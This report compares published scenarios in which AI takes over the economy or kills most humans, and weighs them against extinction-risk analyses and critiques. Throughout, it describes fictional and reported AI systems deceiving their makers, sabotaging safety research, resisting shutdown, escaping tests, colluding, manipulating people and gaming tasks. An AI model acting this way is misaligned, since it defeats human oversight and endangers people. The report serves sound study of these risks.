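# Scenarios of AI Economic Takeover and Mass Human Death, Compared with Published Analyses of Extinction Risk

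## What the scenarios say and the steps they share

For about two decades, some researchers have argued that sufficiently advanced AI could kill most or all people. Some describe machines that seize power suddenly, while others describe an economy that gradually stops needing people and eventually stops feeding them. Goedecke notes in *They really do think AI might kill everyone* that Eliezer Yudkowsky, the writer most closely associated with the idea, has published on it since at least 2008, long before today's AI systems.

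It reached a mass audience in September 2026. On September 8 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. He had worked for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a vast body of text. In posts on X that NDTV reproduced, he accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence" and wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" within the decade. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026), he called the companies' safety work inadequate to the competitive pressure around it, though not fake, and argued that private companies should not make such a decision alone.

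Two colleagues still at Anthropic then publicly agreed with him. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's work on alignment (making AI systems pursue what their developers intend), wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance above 10% within a decade and added that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads a team on the oversight of AI systems, stressed that he spoke only for himself, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026). Marks wrote that AI developers think their technology could cause human extinction "or similarly bad outcomes" (Axios, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*), and that more senior employees tend to be more worried.

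Hubinger rates the risk from present models as low, NDTV reports. His warnings are about superintelligence, which does not exist yet and would far exceed the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, including strategy. He worries that it could arise from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do the next round of research. He said this process is happening faster than Anthropic had thought.

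The statements are good evidence of what well-placed people believe, but they contain almost nothing about how the deaths would happen. Coxon later conceded that it is "very difficult to convey specific scenarios" (ABC News, *A look at AI doomsday scenarios*, 2026). Critics suspected marketing, since both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. Coxon told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that he left two months before any of his Anthropic equity would have vested, though he still holds equity in OpenAI. He also said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep ahead of competitors, but feared that it would. The size of the audience is no evidence either way. Coxon's posts drew more than 100 million views, against 6.1 million for a very similar resignation from OpenAI in 2024. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) attributes much of the difference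 to timing, because the public had turned against data centres in the meantime.

Journalists and academics tried to supply the missing part. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* offered two broad paths, in which people either turn powerful AI into a weapon or lose control of it. The AI researcher Toby Walsh ranked five scenarios from least to most probable in Information Age's *How would AI actually kill all humans?* (2026). His list runs from means no human could foresee, through a machine that turns all matter into paperclips because its designers told it to make paperclips, to an engineered virus. Free Press Journal's *Could AI Wipe Out Humanity?* summarises the other two as nuclear miscalculation and social disruption through misinformation.

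Lists like this are hard to compare because they mix different kinds of things. A virus is a means of killing, while the paperclip machine illustrates a motive, and it could use a virus. A nuclear miscalculation may involve no motive. The scenarios are easier to compare if we ask separately what the outcome is, who, if anyone, intends it, and what has to happen along the way.

### What "doom" covers

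People in the field use p(doom) as shorthand for a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes a catastrophe, but they disagree about what counts as one. According to Axios, some mean the death of everyone, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. This report therefore needs separate names for four outcomes.

Extinction means the death of every human being. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, uses the word in this literal sense when it calls human extinction the default outcome if governments do not step in. A team at RAND, an American policy research institute, applied the same standard. A team member wrote in Scientific American that a global catastrophe or a societal collapse "was not enough for us".

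Near-extinction means that most people die but some survive. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI and has since joined its board, expects humanity to lose control of superintelligence permanently if developers build it without better alignment. He wrote that "most people could die" in that case, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). His claim is weaker than Hubinger's "all humans", and he is more confident about the loss of control than about the deaths.

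Disempowerment is the lasting loss of humanity's ability to steer its own future, whether or not people die. Loss of control is a situation in which AI systems act outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. The two often occur together, but either can occur alone. A rogue program that copied itself across thousands of rented servers, and that no one could find and delete, would be a loss of control even if governments, companies and armies carried on as before. People could also disempower themselves without any AI system breaking a rule, by handing over one decision after another to AI until they could no longer take them back.

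Mass death is a further event in both cases, and it can also happen without either. For example, a small group could kill billions by releasing a virus designed with AI, even if every AI system involved did exactly as its users asked. Many writers nonetheless treat the outcomes as one. One contributor to Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (2026) expects that humanity "could be completely disempowered and go extinct", quickly or gradually, as though disempowerment led to extinction. Whether it does is one of the main points in dispute.

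Official documents also define loss of control differently. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), from the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, compares two leading definitions. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI refers to people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The International AI Safety Report, a scientific review by a large international panel, requires that there be no clear path to regaining control. A coding agent that wiped a company's production database against explicit instructions would arguably meet the first definition but not the second, because its users could stop it. This report uses the second, stricter definition.

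To bring some order to this, Stix and colleagues propose three grades of severity:

- Deviation covers events that cause some harm or inconvenience and are easy to contain.
- Bounded loss of control covers events that cause great damage and are difficult to contain, though people can still do so, perhaps at great cost.
- Strict loss of control covers events that are maximally severe and permanent, above all human extinction.

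To arrive at these grades, they read 130 works and found 40 scenarios that fit at least one of four definitions of loss of control. They kept the 12 whose outcomes were concrete enough to price and placed each on a scale from 0 to 100 according to the logarithm of its economic cost, with one dollar at 0 and $550 trillion at 100. The line between Deviation and Bounded loss of control is at 62, or about $1.4 billion, an inflation-adjusted threshold that the US government has used to identify national-level events. The least costly of the 12 scenarios, at roughly $30 billion, scores about 71. Eight of the 12 count as Bounded, and the other four, all extinction scenarios, count as Strict.

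The grades are useful only for sorting. The graph plots severity against persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it has begun), but both are calculated from the same dollar figure, so an event can never score high on one and low on the other. Extinction also passes the test of concreteness more easily than other outcomes because its scale doesn't need to be worked out, as the researchers acknowledge. Four of the 12 scenarios end in extinction, but that number reflects what people have written about and isn't evidence of how likely extinction is.

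The scale also has a gap, because Stix and colleagues leave disempowerment out of scope, citing its "uncertain nature". Extinction clearly belongs under Strict loss of control, and near-extinction would presumably fall at the upper end of Bounded if the survivors could recover. The scale does not settle where to place a world in which eight billion people live under permanent machine rule, although such a world seems to meet the threshold for Strict loss of control, the point at which humanity loses control over its future in an absolute sense.

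In the summer of 2026, models at OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of test environments and into the systems of real companies. Marks cited these events as grounds for alarm, but the Playbook would class them as Deviations, at the low end of its scale, unless the damage exceeded $1.4 billion. The Playbook acknowledges that some Deviations may be early warnings of worse events.

### Who, if anyone, intends the killing

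*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) sorts the scenarios by who is responsible rather than by severity. Andrew Critch is an AI researcher at Berkeley, and Jacob Tsimerman is a mathematician at Toronto. They wrote the paper for people who hear that AI could end humanity and reply "But how?" Their term "omnicide" covers events that kill all or almost all humans, so it includes near-extinction.

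The first question in Critch and Tsimerman's decision tree is whether anyone intended to kill. If nobody did, the omnicide is unintentional. Otherwise, the category depends on who had the intention: states, institutions such as companies, individuals, or the AI itself. A scenario goes into the first category that fits, so the five don't overlap. Borrowing from the law of homicide, they count an event as intentional even if someone meant to kill only a few people and nearly everyone died as a result.

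Each branch has a story. In the one about states, governments program their red lines into fleets of automated drones. One crossing triggers a counterattack that crosses another line, and the escalation ends in a global war that nobody can stop. In the story about institutions, robotics companies that can mine and manufacture for themselves come into armed conflict with their own governments, and one company releases a lethal pathogen while keeping the vaccine to bargain with. In the story about individuals, terrorists rehearse the destruction of humanity in simulated worlds until their plan works. In the story about AI, two systems announce that they control the internet and win a war with the help of human allies. They then build a robot economy in private, and once it no longer needs people, they use living things, including people, as raw material. In the unintentional case, a machine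 economy crowds out farming until people starve.

The tree is exhaustive, as claimed, but only because it sorts events by whether they involve an intention to kill. It assigns no probabilities and leaves out extinction through falling birth rates. It also has trouble classifying killing that is foreseen but is not the goal. Goedecke compares a possible AI to people who pave over an anthill to build a road. Such a system would know that its projects kill people, but killing them would not be its purpose. Critch and Tsimerman treat harvesting people for materials as intentional but the slower destruction of the human food supply as unintentional, and the line between the two is not obvious.

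In three of the five branches, humans intend to kill, a fact that talk of "AI killing everyone" tends to obscure. States, companies or terrorists could cause mass death using AI systems that follow instructions. The economic takeover described in popular accounts belongs mainly to the other two branches, where either the AI intends the deaths or nobody does.

### The six steps

The stories of economic takeover differ a good deal in pace and detail. Most of them nonetheless need the same six things to happen.

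1. *AI surpasses people at nearly all work, including strategy.* Recursive self-improvement is the usual route. Strategy matters because a system that excelled at science but planned poorly might be easy to outmanoeuvre.
2. *It pursues aims that conflict with human interests.* The usual explanation is misalignment, a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intended. Marks says that researchers have no reliable way to prevent this, only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior", as Nolan quotes him. In the slower stories the conflict can be more ordinary: the machines pursue profit, as their owners wished, and profit no longer requires that people eat.
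3. *It gains control of the economy or of force.* It may seize control, which is an AI takeover in the strict sense: AI systems gain decisive power against the wishes of people. Or people may hand control over piece by piece as they replace themselves in the economy, the state and culture, a process known as gradual disempowerment.
4. *It can sustain itself without human labour.* This requires a self-sufficient AI economy, meaning mines, factories, power plants and robots that can maintain and extend themselves.
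5. *People die, by violence or because they lose the means to live.*
6. *The deaths reach most or all of humanity.*

The order of the steps can vary. In Critch and Tsimerman's story about institutions, the companies can supply themselves well before any fighting starts, whereas in their story about AI rulers, the AIs take power first and build the robot economy afterwards. The steps are also linked, since a system that outperformed people at nearly all work could more easily gain power and design the robots that replace human workers.

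The fourth step, self-sufficiency, is a condition for one important kind of scenario, in which an AI deliberately kills people and intends to outlast them. An AI that killed the staff of its power stations before it could replace them would soon lose its electricity, so a system that aims to keep running has a reason to leave people alive until it can do without them. Mass death could still happen without self-sufficiency if a system were indifferent to its own survival or set off a war by mistake.

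Popular accounts focus on how AI's abilities grow and how it might kill people, with much less detail on the steps between. A public radio report, WBHM's *As AI advances, doomers warn the superintelligence apocalypse is nigh*, moves in a single sentence from AI that improves itself to humans as "obstacles to be swept aside". Axios describes how a rogue system might evade oversight, copy itself and attack infrastructure, but not what would keep it running afterwards. Goedecke ranks a pathogen, a nuclear war and an army of hijacked robots by plausibility, but describes the robots only as killers and doesn't cover who or what would repair power lines or make computer chips.

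Shorter accounts usually illustrate conflicting aims with an analogy, such as the paperclips or the anthill, and mention AI gaining control only in a phrase. *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) quotes Coxon's statement that AI systems will soon "acquire real power and resources", but Coxon did not say how. Walsh, unusually, objects at this step that intelligence is not the same as power. Only longer scenarios describe the self-sufficient economy, such as Critch and Tsimerman's or *AI 2027*, a detailed forecast by the nonprofit AI Futures Project.

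The last step, from very many deaths to all or nearly all, gets the least argument. Goedecke considers the objection that some people would survive in remote places, and answers that the right policies would be the same whether AI might kill 99% of humanity or 100%, and that a system able to kill almost everyone could probably "finish the job somehow". The policy point is reasonable, but the claim about ability assumes what it needs to show, because a weapon that kills most people in connected cities may not reach isolated groups, and finding them is a different task. Killing 99% of humanity would also leave about 80 million people alive, so, unlike extinction, it might allow some recovery.

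## Fast takeover, in which AI builds its own industry and then kills

The longer scenarios try to explain what the short accounts leave out, especially how an AI system could get from software to factories. On the fast-takeover view, AI would go from being able to do AI research to running the world in only a few years. A misaligned system would look harmless during those years and turn on people only once it no longer needed them.

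The most detailed version is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a story written as a forecast, which follows an invented American company, OpenBrain, from mid-2025 onwards. Daniel Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher and Eli Lifland is a highly ranked forecaster. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it more readable. The team aimed for predictive accuracy, running about 25 tabletop exercises and taking comments from more than 100 people, but they concede in the PDF edition that "much of this is guesswork". They considered 2027 the single most likely year for human-level AI, though their median dates were somewhat later. By publication, Kokotajlo's median for the start of rapid self-improvement had slipped to 2028, according to *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander's announcement of the project on his blog Astral Codex Ten.

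The story has two endings. In the "race" ending, which the team wrote first, humanity dies. In the other, OpenBrain slows down and people stay in control.

### The race ending, step by step

OpenBrain's strategy is to build AI that speeds up AI research. *AI 2027* measures the speedup with a "progress multiplier". A multiplier of 1.5 means that a week of research with AI yields as much algorithmic progress as a week and a half without it. Better algorithms account for about half of AI progress, and extra computing power for the rest. The multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026, 3 in January 2027, 4 in March, 10 in June and about 50 in September.

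In March 2027, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of a model called Agent-3, which together match 50,000 of the best human programmers working at 30 times normal speed. Research becomes only four times faster, because experiments still take computing time and programming is only part of the work. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, had found that the length of coding tasks AI can complete was doubling every few months. The team extended this trend, allowed for the gap between test tasks and real work, and arrived at March 2027 for the first superhuman programmer. It then estimated how long each later milestone would take if only humans worked on the software, and shortened those estimates to allow for growing help from AI. This puts superintelligence in December 2027. The team thinks the real process could plausibly run up to five times slower or faster.

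The misaligned successor, Agent-4, arrives in September 2027. OpenBrain trains it mainly to succeed at difficult tasks and can check its honesty only in narrow areas, so training often rewards appearing honest as much as being honest. Agent-4 ends up with a mix of drives to keep doing AI research, gain knowledge and influence, and avoid shutdown. It gives almost no weight to what people want. It holds back on the safety research that might expose it, and it plans to make its replacement, Agent-5, loyal to Agent-4 rather than OpenBrain.

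In OpenBrain's tests, random noise makes copies of Agent-4 better at some alignment tasks, as if the model had been sabotaging them, and probes of its internal activity pick up signs of deception. This evidence isn't proof, and DeepCent, the Chinese rival, is two months behind. In October a whistleblower leaks the evidence to the press. A joint committee of company and government representatives then votes six to four to keep using Agent-4. The slowdown ending branches off at this vote.

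By December 2027 Agent-5 is advising members of Congress, cabinet officials and military leaders. The scenario deliberately gives it no hypnotic powers. It lobbies, trades favours and offers better advice than anyone else can. It might be able to stage a coup at this point, but people could probably still shut it down, so it works through existing institutions.

An arms race then leads both countries to build factories. During 2028 Agent-5 convinces the American military that China is building terrifying new weapons and promises a defence within months, while the Chinese AI makes the same case to Beijing about the United States. Both governments create special economic zones, where AI plans production and officials waive the usual rules. Investors put in trillions of dollars. Workers who have lost their jobs to AI come for the high pay and build the factories, following Agent-5's instructions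 on phones and augmented-reality glasses. Most of the new capacity is used to expand production further, and by the end of the year the zones produce a million robots a month.

In this scenario, growth is assumed to speed up roughly thirtyfold (about 1.5 orders of magnitude), which would cut the economy's doubling time from roughly 20 years to about eight months. This rate is based on comparisons with factories and living things. A car factory produces its own weight in cars in less than a year, so a fully robotic economy might copy itself about as quickly, and plants and insects can double in weeks. But a car factory depends on mines, chip plants and power stations that it does not build, so the comparison leaves much uncertainty about whether such fast growth is feasible.

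In 2029 the two countries make peace. At the AIs' suggestion, they replace both systems with a joint successor, Consensus-1, supposedly designed to want both nations to flourish. It is actually a bargain between two misaligned systems to avoid fighting each other. Most diseases become curable, poverty ends, and people who no longer have real work collect a luxurious basic income. Everyone knows that the AIs could overpower humanity, but their trust grows with each week that passes without incident.

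By early 2030 the robot economy has filled the zones and large parts of the ocean. It gets permission to spread into land where people live, and for about three months it builds around them. In mid-2030 Consensus-1 decides that people are too much of an impediment. It kills almost everyone with biological weapons, and drones hunt down the rest.

The story is a strong case for the fast-takeover view because people willingly go along with most of it. The AI needs no secret factories, since people supply the money, labour and permits for reasons that make sense to them at the time. Rivalry with China makes each pause look reckless. The AI also loses little by waiting, because every month makes it safer from retaliation. In *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander places the killing at the point when AI has automated enough of the economy to survive without people.

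The assumption most open to challenge comes earlier, in March 2027, when OpenBrain lets its models reason in long strings of numbers that people cannot read. The team writes that if the first automated researchers still reason mostly in honest English, misalignment will be much easier to notice and the story will be "importantly different and more optimistic".

### Two other stories and their survivors

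*How AI Takeover Might Happen in Two Years*, by AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer, tells a shorter and more violent story about a model called U3. Clymer describes the story as his "worst nightmare" rather than a prediction, and he does not expect progress to be that fast. A third story, about a model called Sable, takes up the middle of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The story illustrates one way the book's general argument could play out.

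| Step | Agent-4 and its successors | U3 | Sable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI surpasses people | Automated research leads to superintelligence in December 2027 | U3 improves itself within months, to about 1,000 times the speed of human experts | Sable becomes a capable strategist while working on a large set of mathematics problems |
| Its aims conflict with theirs | Drives from training, with no concern for people | A helpful persona decays, but a trace of morality remains | Strange preferences that its makers never intended |
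| It gains control | People hand it over, through lobbying and an arms race | It hacks data centres, provokes a war between the US and China, then attacks | It escapes, gathers money and human helpers, then causes a pandemic |
| It can do without human labour | Before the killing | About four years after most people have died | After the pandemic, as robots replace lost workers |
| People die | Biological weapons and drones, in 2030 | War, engineered pathogens and hunger, from mid-2026 | A pandemic in several waves, and later the remaking of the planet |
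| How many die | Everyone | About 97% | Everyone |

The order of the fourth and fifth steps makes a large difference. U3 cannot wait for governments to give it factories, because its rivals, some of them loyal to their makers, are growing stronger. It wrecks industrial society first and then tries to rebuild faster than anyone else, from bases it has stocked in advance. It then depends on human recruits, and robots do not outnumber human labourers until 2031. One reader objected in a comment on Clymer's story that 3% of humanity could not keep the necessary industry going, so the AI would soon stop working. The objection barely applies to *AI 2027*, where the robot economy is already running when the killing starts.

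The survivors' fate depends mostly on U3's values. They number about 240 million, or three per cent of humanity. U3 first finds some of them useful as workers. Later it could easily kill them all, but by then keeping them "alive and happy" takes very little of its resources, and it has enough morality left over from its training to do so. It houses them in glass domes, where they live comfortably but decide nothing important. In this report's terms, the story ends in near-extinction and disempowerment.

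Agent-4 has no such remnant. *AI 2027* likens Agent-4's concern for human preferences to most people's concern for the preferences of insects, and its successors leave nobody alive. They scan the victims' brains and store the copies "for future study or revival", but this is still extinction by any ordinary standard. Sable leaves no survivors either, because nothing it values requires living people. Whether a quarter of a billion people survive therefore depends on a small difference in what training leaves behind, and nobody knows how to predict that difference.

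The three stories agree on a good deal, but they are not three independent pieces of evidence. Clymer thanks Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen, another *AI 2027* author, for conversations that inspired his story. All three also depend on AI that reasons in a form people cannot read. U3, Agent-4 and Sable all think in numerical vectors. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a note on a video retelling of the book, lists this ability of Sable's among several that today's most powerful models lack but could plausibly gain within a few years. The video's makers changed the story partly to bring it closer to current systems.

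In *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*, the physicist Shahin Kaveh (2026) criticizes extinction scenarios for spending tens of thousands of words on misaligned software and then covering humanity's death in "two or three vague paragraphs". *AI 2027* is even briefer, describing the killing in three sentences. Kaveh thinks these priorities are backwards, because whether and how a superior machine would kill nearly everyone is the part most in need of argument.

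Clymer is an exception, devoting a large share of his story to the preparation of the weapon, the war, the collapse and the fighting that follows. But he also interrupts the plot to say that he has not studied biology seriously since high school and that his guesses are "probably wildly off". His dates are also inconsistent, since the attack comes in June 2026, two weeks after the start of a war that begins in July. The extra detail makes the killing easier to imagine but does little to show that it would work.

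### The argument behind the stories

MIRI's general argument does not depend on any of these scenarios. MIRI published *The Problem* on its website in February 2025 and on the discussion forum LessWrong that August (*The problem*, 2025). *The Problem* presents the argument in four parts.

The fast takeover scenario begins with the claim that AI will not stop at human level. Within about a year, Go programs went from losing to the weakest professionals to beating the strongest, and AlphaGo Zero surpassed every human player after three days without seeing a human game. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. Developers can add computing power to an AI, whereas the width of the birth canal limits the size of a human brain. There is good evidence that machines can pass the human level. However, a program can practise Go millions of times under fixed rules, which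 is not possible in scientific research or politics, so AlphaGo Zero's three days may be a poor guide to how quickly AI would improve in those fields.

MIRI next claims that a superintelligence would pursue goals. Long projects keep running into obstacles, and a system that can finish them must notice each obstacle and work around it. MIRI regards this persistence as nearly the same thing as having a goal, and it requires no feelings or humanlike desires. The chess program Stockfish has none, but it adjusts to every move and keeps playing to win. A general system with this persistence would treat shutdown, or a change to its goals, as another obstacle. It would also tend to seek resources and influence, which are called instrumental goals because they help with almost any other aim. Stockfish is an imperfect example, since it never resists when someone closes the program. MIRI's case depends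 on how a system would act if it had the same persistence and also understood the wider world, including off switches.

MIRI then argues that the goals would be wrong. Developers train a modern AI system rather than writing it line by line, and training shapes billions of numbers whose workings nobody fully understands. Developers may choose a goal that turns out badly when a powerful system takes it to extremes, which is a failure of outer alignment. Or the system may end up with a different goal from the one they chose, which is a failure of inner alignment. MIRI considers inner alignment the more fundamental problem because developers cannot yet reliably instil any particular goal.

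Its main analogy is evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes but produced creatures that like sugar and invented junk food. The analogy is suggestive, but developers, unlike evolution, can test a model, look inside it and train it again. MIRI answers that many of the problems will not appear until a system is already dangerous, so the first serious attempt has to succeed.

The last step in the argument is that wrong goals would be lethal. A superintelligence would compete with people for resources and control, and most of the worlds it might want to create would leave no room for human life. Humans would then go extinct even if the system were not hostile to them. The strength of this step depends on what a system in control would gain by killing people.

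### Trusting the ending more than the path

MIRI's leaders put the chance of extinction "upward of 90%" if governments do not act soon and aggressively, yet they say nobody can predict what a superintelligence would do. They see no contradiction, because a beginner playing Stockfish can predict that they will lose without being able to predict its moves. *The problem* argues that most of the possible outcomes are bad, and calls it a fallacy to treat good and bad outcomes as equally likely just because the details are unknown. *AI 2027* makes a similar chess comparison at the point where its AIs overtake people, and disclaims any attachment to its particular plot.

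Kaveh rejects the comparison with chess, where the stronger player can work everything out from the board. In the physical world, even a brilliant planner has to move materials, wait for construction and prepare an attack without anyone noticing. The odds of takeover also depend on how AI develops. A commenter on the LessWrong edition of *The problem* judges that takeover would be about a third as likely if people had three years to work with roughly human-level systems before superintelligence arrived. If that is roughly right, an estimate of 90% is too confident for anyone who does not know how AI will develop.

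The claim is also hard to test because its proponents are confident only about the ending. Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu make this complaint in the title of their critique, *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, which is on the reading list of 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?*. Human extinction would be the decisive observation, but nobody would be left to record it. Short of that, misbehaviour by an AI seems to confirm the theory, while good behaviour does not count against it because the AI may only be waiting for a chance to act.

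The objection is a fair criticism of the conclusion but less so of the premises. Researchers can check whether training instils the goals that developers want, whether models resist changes to those goals, and how fast abilities grow beyond the human level. MIRI could make its case more testable by stating which results would lower its 90% estimate.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026), written a year after the book, reports that Anthropic found nation-state-level hacking ability in its Mythos model in March 2026. On the summer's breakouts, it adds that agents had begun to get loose inside OpenAI as early as May and that agents in one Anthropic incident manipulated people. Groups of agents worked together to cheat on tasks and acquire resources, and some took "self-sacrificial action" on behalf of others.

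These incidents resemble the opening of the Sable story more closely than many critics would have expected in 2025, and they are evidence that capable agents can escape and cooperate against instructions. But the agents had no factories and killed nobody, so the incidents are evidence only about the early steps of the scenario.

### Checking a scenario against events

*AI 2027* is easier to test because it attaches dates and numbers to its claims. Such detail is one of the main reasons to write a scenario, because it exposes gaps that are easy to miss in a general argument and lets readers see later who was right. But each added detail also makes a story more vivid and less likely to come true exactly as told, so readers can easily come away more convinced than they should be.

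Other forecasters deal with this by writing several futures. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, started from 25 factors that could shape the course of AI and built five scenarios, ranging from a new "AI winter" to an intelligence explosion. According to *The future of AI*, CFG chose them partly for their variety, so that governments could test policies against each one. Such a set is useful for planning but harder to judge for accuracy, since one of the five is likely to look roughly right whatever happens. *AI 2027* took a greater risk of being wrong by presenting a best guess, even though it has a second ending.

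*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found in February that progress on quantitative measures was running at about 65% of the predicted pace, and that most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. At that rate, the transition from automated coding to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. In July, Lifland and Kokotajlo raised the figure to about 75%. They were grading their own predictions, though they published their method with the results.

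Their forecast dates had meanwhile started to move earlier again. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for a fully automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Coding counts as fully automated when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for the work. One reason for the change was that Kokotajlo now estimated that the length of coding task models can complete was doubling about every four months, rather than every five and a half. Another was that a new Claude model had impressed him enough to lower his estimate of what full automation requires. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) moved the dates only slightly earlier.

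A much bigger change came on November 10, with *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). It started from an estimate by the evaluators at METR, who judged that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which was about five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, even under their most aggressive model, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been under 4%.

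All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather have only its AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028. Several simpler methods gave dates for the superhuman researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028. Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, reads the METR report similarly and puts the median for superintelligence at perhaps early 2028.

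Much of this striking change rests on one report about one company. Lifland and colleagues name METR's estimate as their single biggest source, and they warn that they published quickly and may have made mistakes. They also couldn't settle on why their earlier model had failed. The new evidence strengthens the case for the first step of the race ending, the automation of AI research. It has no direct bearing on the special economic zones, the robots or the killing, and the scenario's dates for those remain untested.

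Some readers nonetheless drew conclusions about deaths. The safety researcher Buck Shlegeris responded that there was "maybe" a 20% chance that misaligned AI would disrupt ordinary life within a year. He counted death, enslavement and the side effects of wars or biological weapons as disruption, so his figure is not an estimate of extinction. Wennerberg (2026) quotes him in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* and complains that he and the AI Futures Project bury an enormous claim under dry qualifications.

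Lifland and colleagues call it "incredibly urgent" to pause or substantially slow the development of the most advanced AI, because companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher before they use it to build its successors. They would prefer the whole industry to pause first and governments to reach an international agreement afterwards.

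## Slow displacement, in which people lose their place in the economy

In the slow-displacement view, companies, governments and ordinary users hand work over to AI because it is cheaper or better. Over time, the people in power need everyone else less and less, until most of humanity has nothing left to bargain with. This can happen even if each AI system does exactly what its owner asks, whereas in the fast-takeover stories an AI system deceives its makers and later kills them.

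An early version appears in Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019), which starts from the difference between goals that are easy to measure and what people actually want. A police force can reduce reported crime without preventing any, and an investor can grow richer on paper while controlling less. AI would widen this gap because it can try a huge number of strategies and keep whichever improve the measured result. Eventually investors own shares in ever more profitable companies while their advisers manipulate them into believing they have influence. Christiano called this "going out with a whimper", and it requires no deaths. Humanity may even spread through the stars, though its present values would be only one force among many. The destruction comes in the essay's second half, where AI systems that seek influence stop cooperating during a war or another crisis, and people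 cannot regain control.

Six years later, *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) named the idea and stated it most fully. By October 2026 the idea had reached the popular press, in CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*.

### Why institutions serve people

Economies, states and cultures give most people much of what they need, though with many failures. They do so partly because people deliberately steer them by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues give more weight to the fact that these systems cannot run without human labour and thought, which is easy to overlook because it has always been true.

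Most consumers can buy things because someone pays them to work. When the paper came out in January 2025, consumer spending made up about 70% of US GDP, and labour's share of GDP had stayed near 60% for more than a century. If companies bought AI labour instead, workers would lose their wages, and companies would no longer have to produce what those workers need.

Governments depend on people as taxpayers, soldiers, police officers and clerks. If a government treats people too badly, they may revolt, or its officials may refuse to carry out orders. AI could generate the tax revenue, replace much of the security apparatus and draft the laws.

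Culture is the most speculative of the three cases. Ideas and customs have always needed human followers, so a movement that ruins its followers tends to die out with them. If AI systems wrote and spread most cultural content, a harmful ideology could survive without human followers. The paper's early example is Sydney, a volatile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted about it, the posts entered the training data of later models, and models from other companies now adopt the personality after a few lines of prompting. Kulveit and colleagues accept that Sydney did little harm.

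They also explain why people would allow the change. A company can copy an AI worker in moments, whereas a human expert takes years to train, and employers of humans must also deal with minimum wages, payroll taxes and safety rules. Students who think AI will soon do a job also have less reason to train for it, which leaves employers with fewer skilled people to choose from.

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) describes how displacement might happen inside a large company. An AI system does a junior analyst's work for $10,000 a year, at least 80% less than the analyst costs. At first the company fires nobody and just hires fewer graduates. Then a recession gives it a reason for layoffs, better systems take over middle management, and in the final and most speculative stage the board replaces the chief executive with an AI system. A company that holds back at any stage falls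 behind its competitors.

Drago and Laine named their essay series after the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and leave more of their people poor. A government that lives on oil revenue earns little extra by building schools. Drago and Laine expect AI to give every government and large company an even stronger incentive not to invest in people, because an oil state still needs some human workers and soldiers. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of government revenue in the average OECD country, whereas oil supplies about 30% of Norway's revenue and 75% of Saudi Arabia's. They would consider it a warning sign if taxes on AI companies and other large firms approached those oil shares, because governments would then depend much less on their citizens' work.

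### How one loss could lead to another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the connections that might let these systems correct one another can also do harm. A state can tax AI companies, voters can replace a government, and public opinion can put pressure on both. But the tobacco industry spent decades using its money to influence both laws and attitudes. AI companies could do the same to win looser rules, earn more and then lobby harder.

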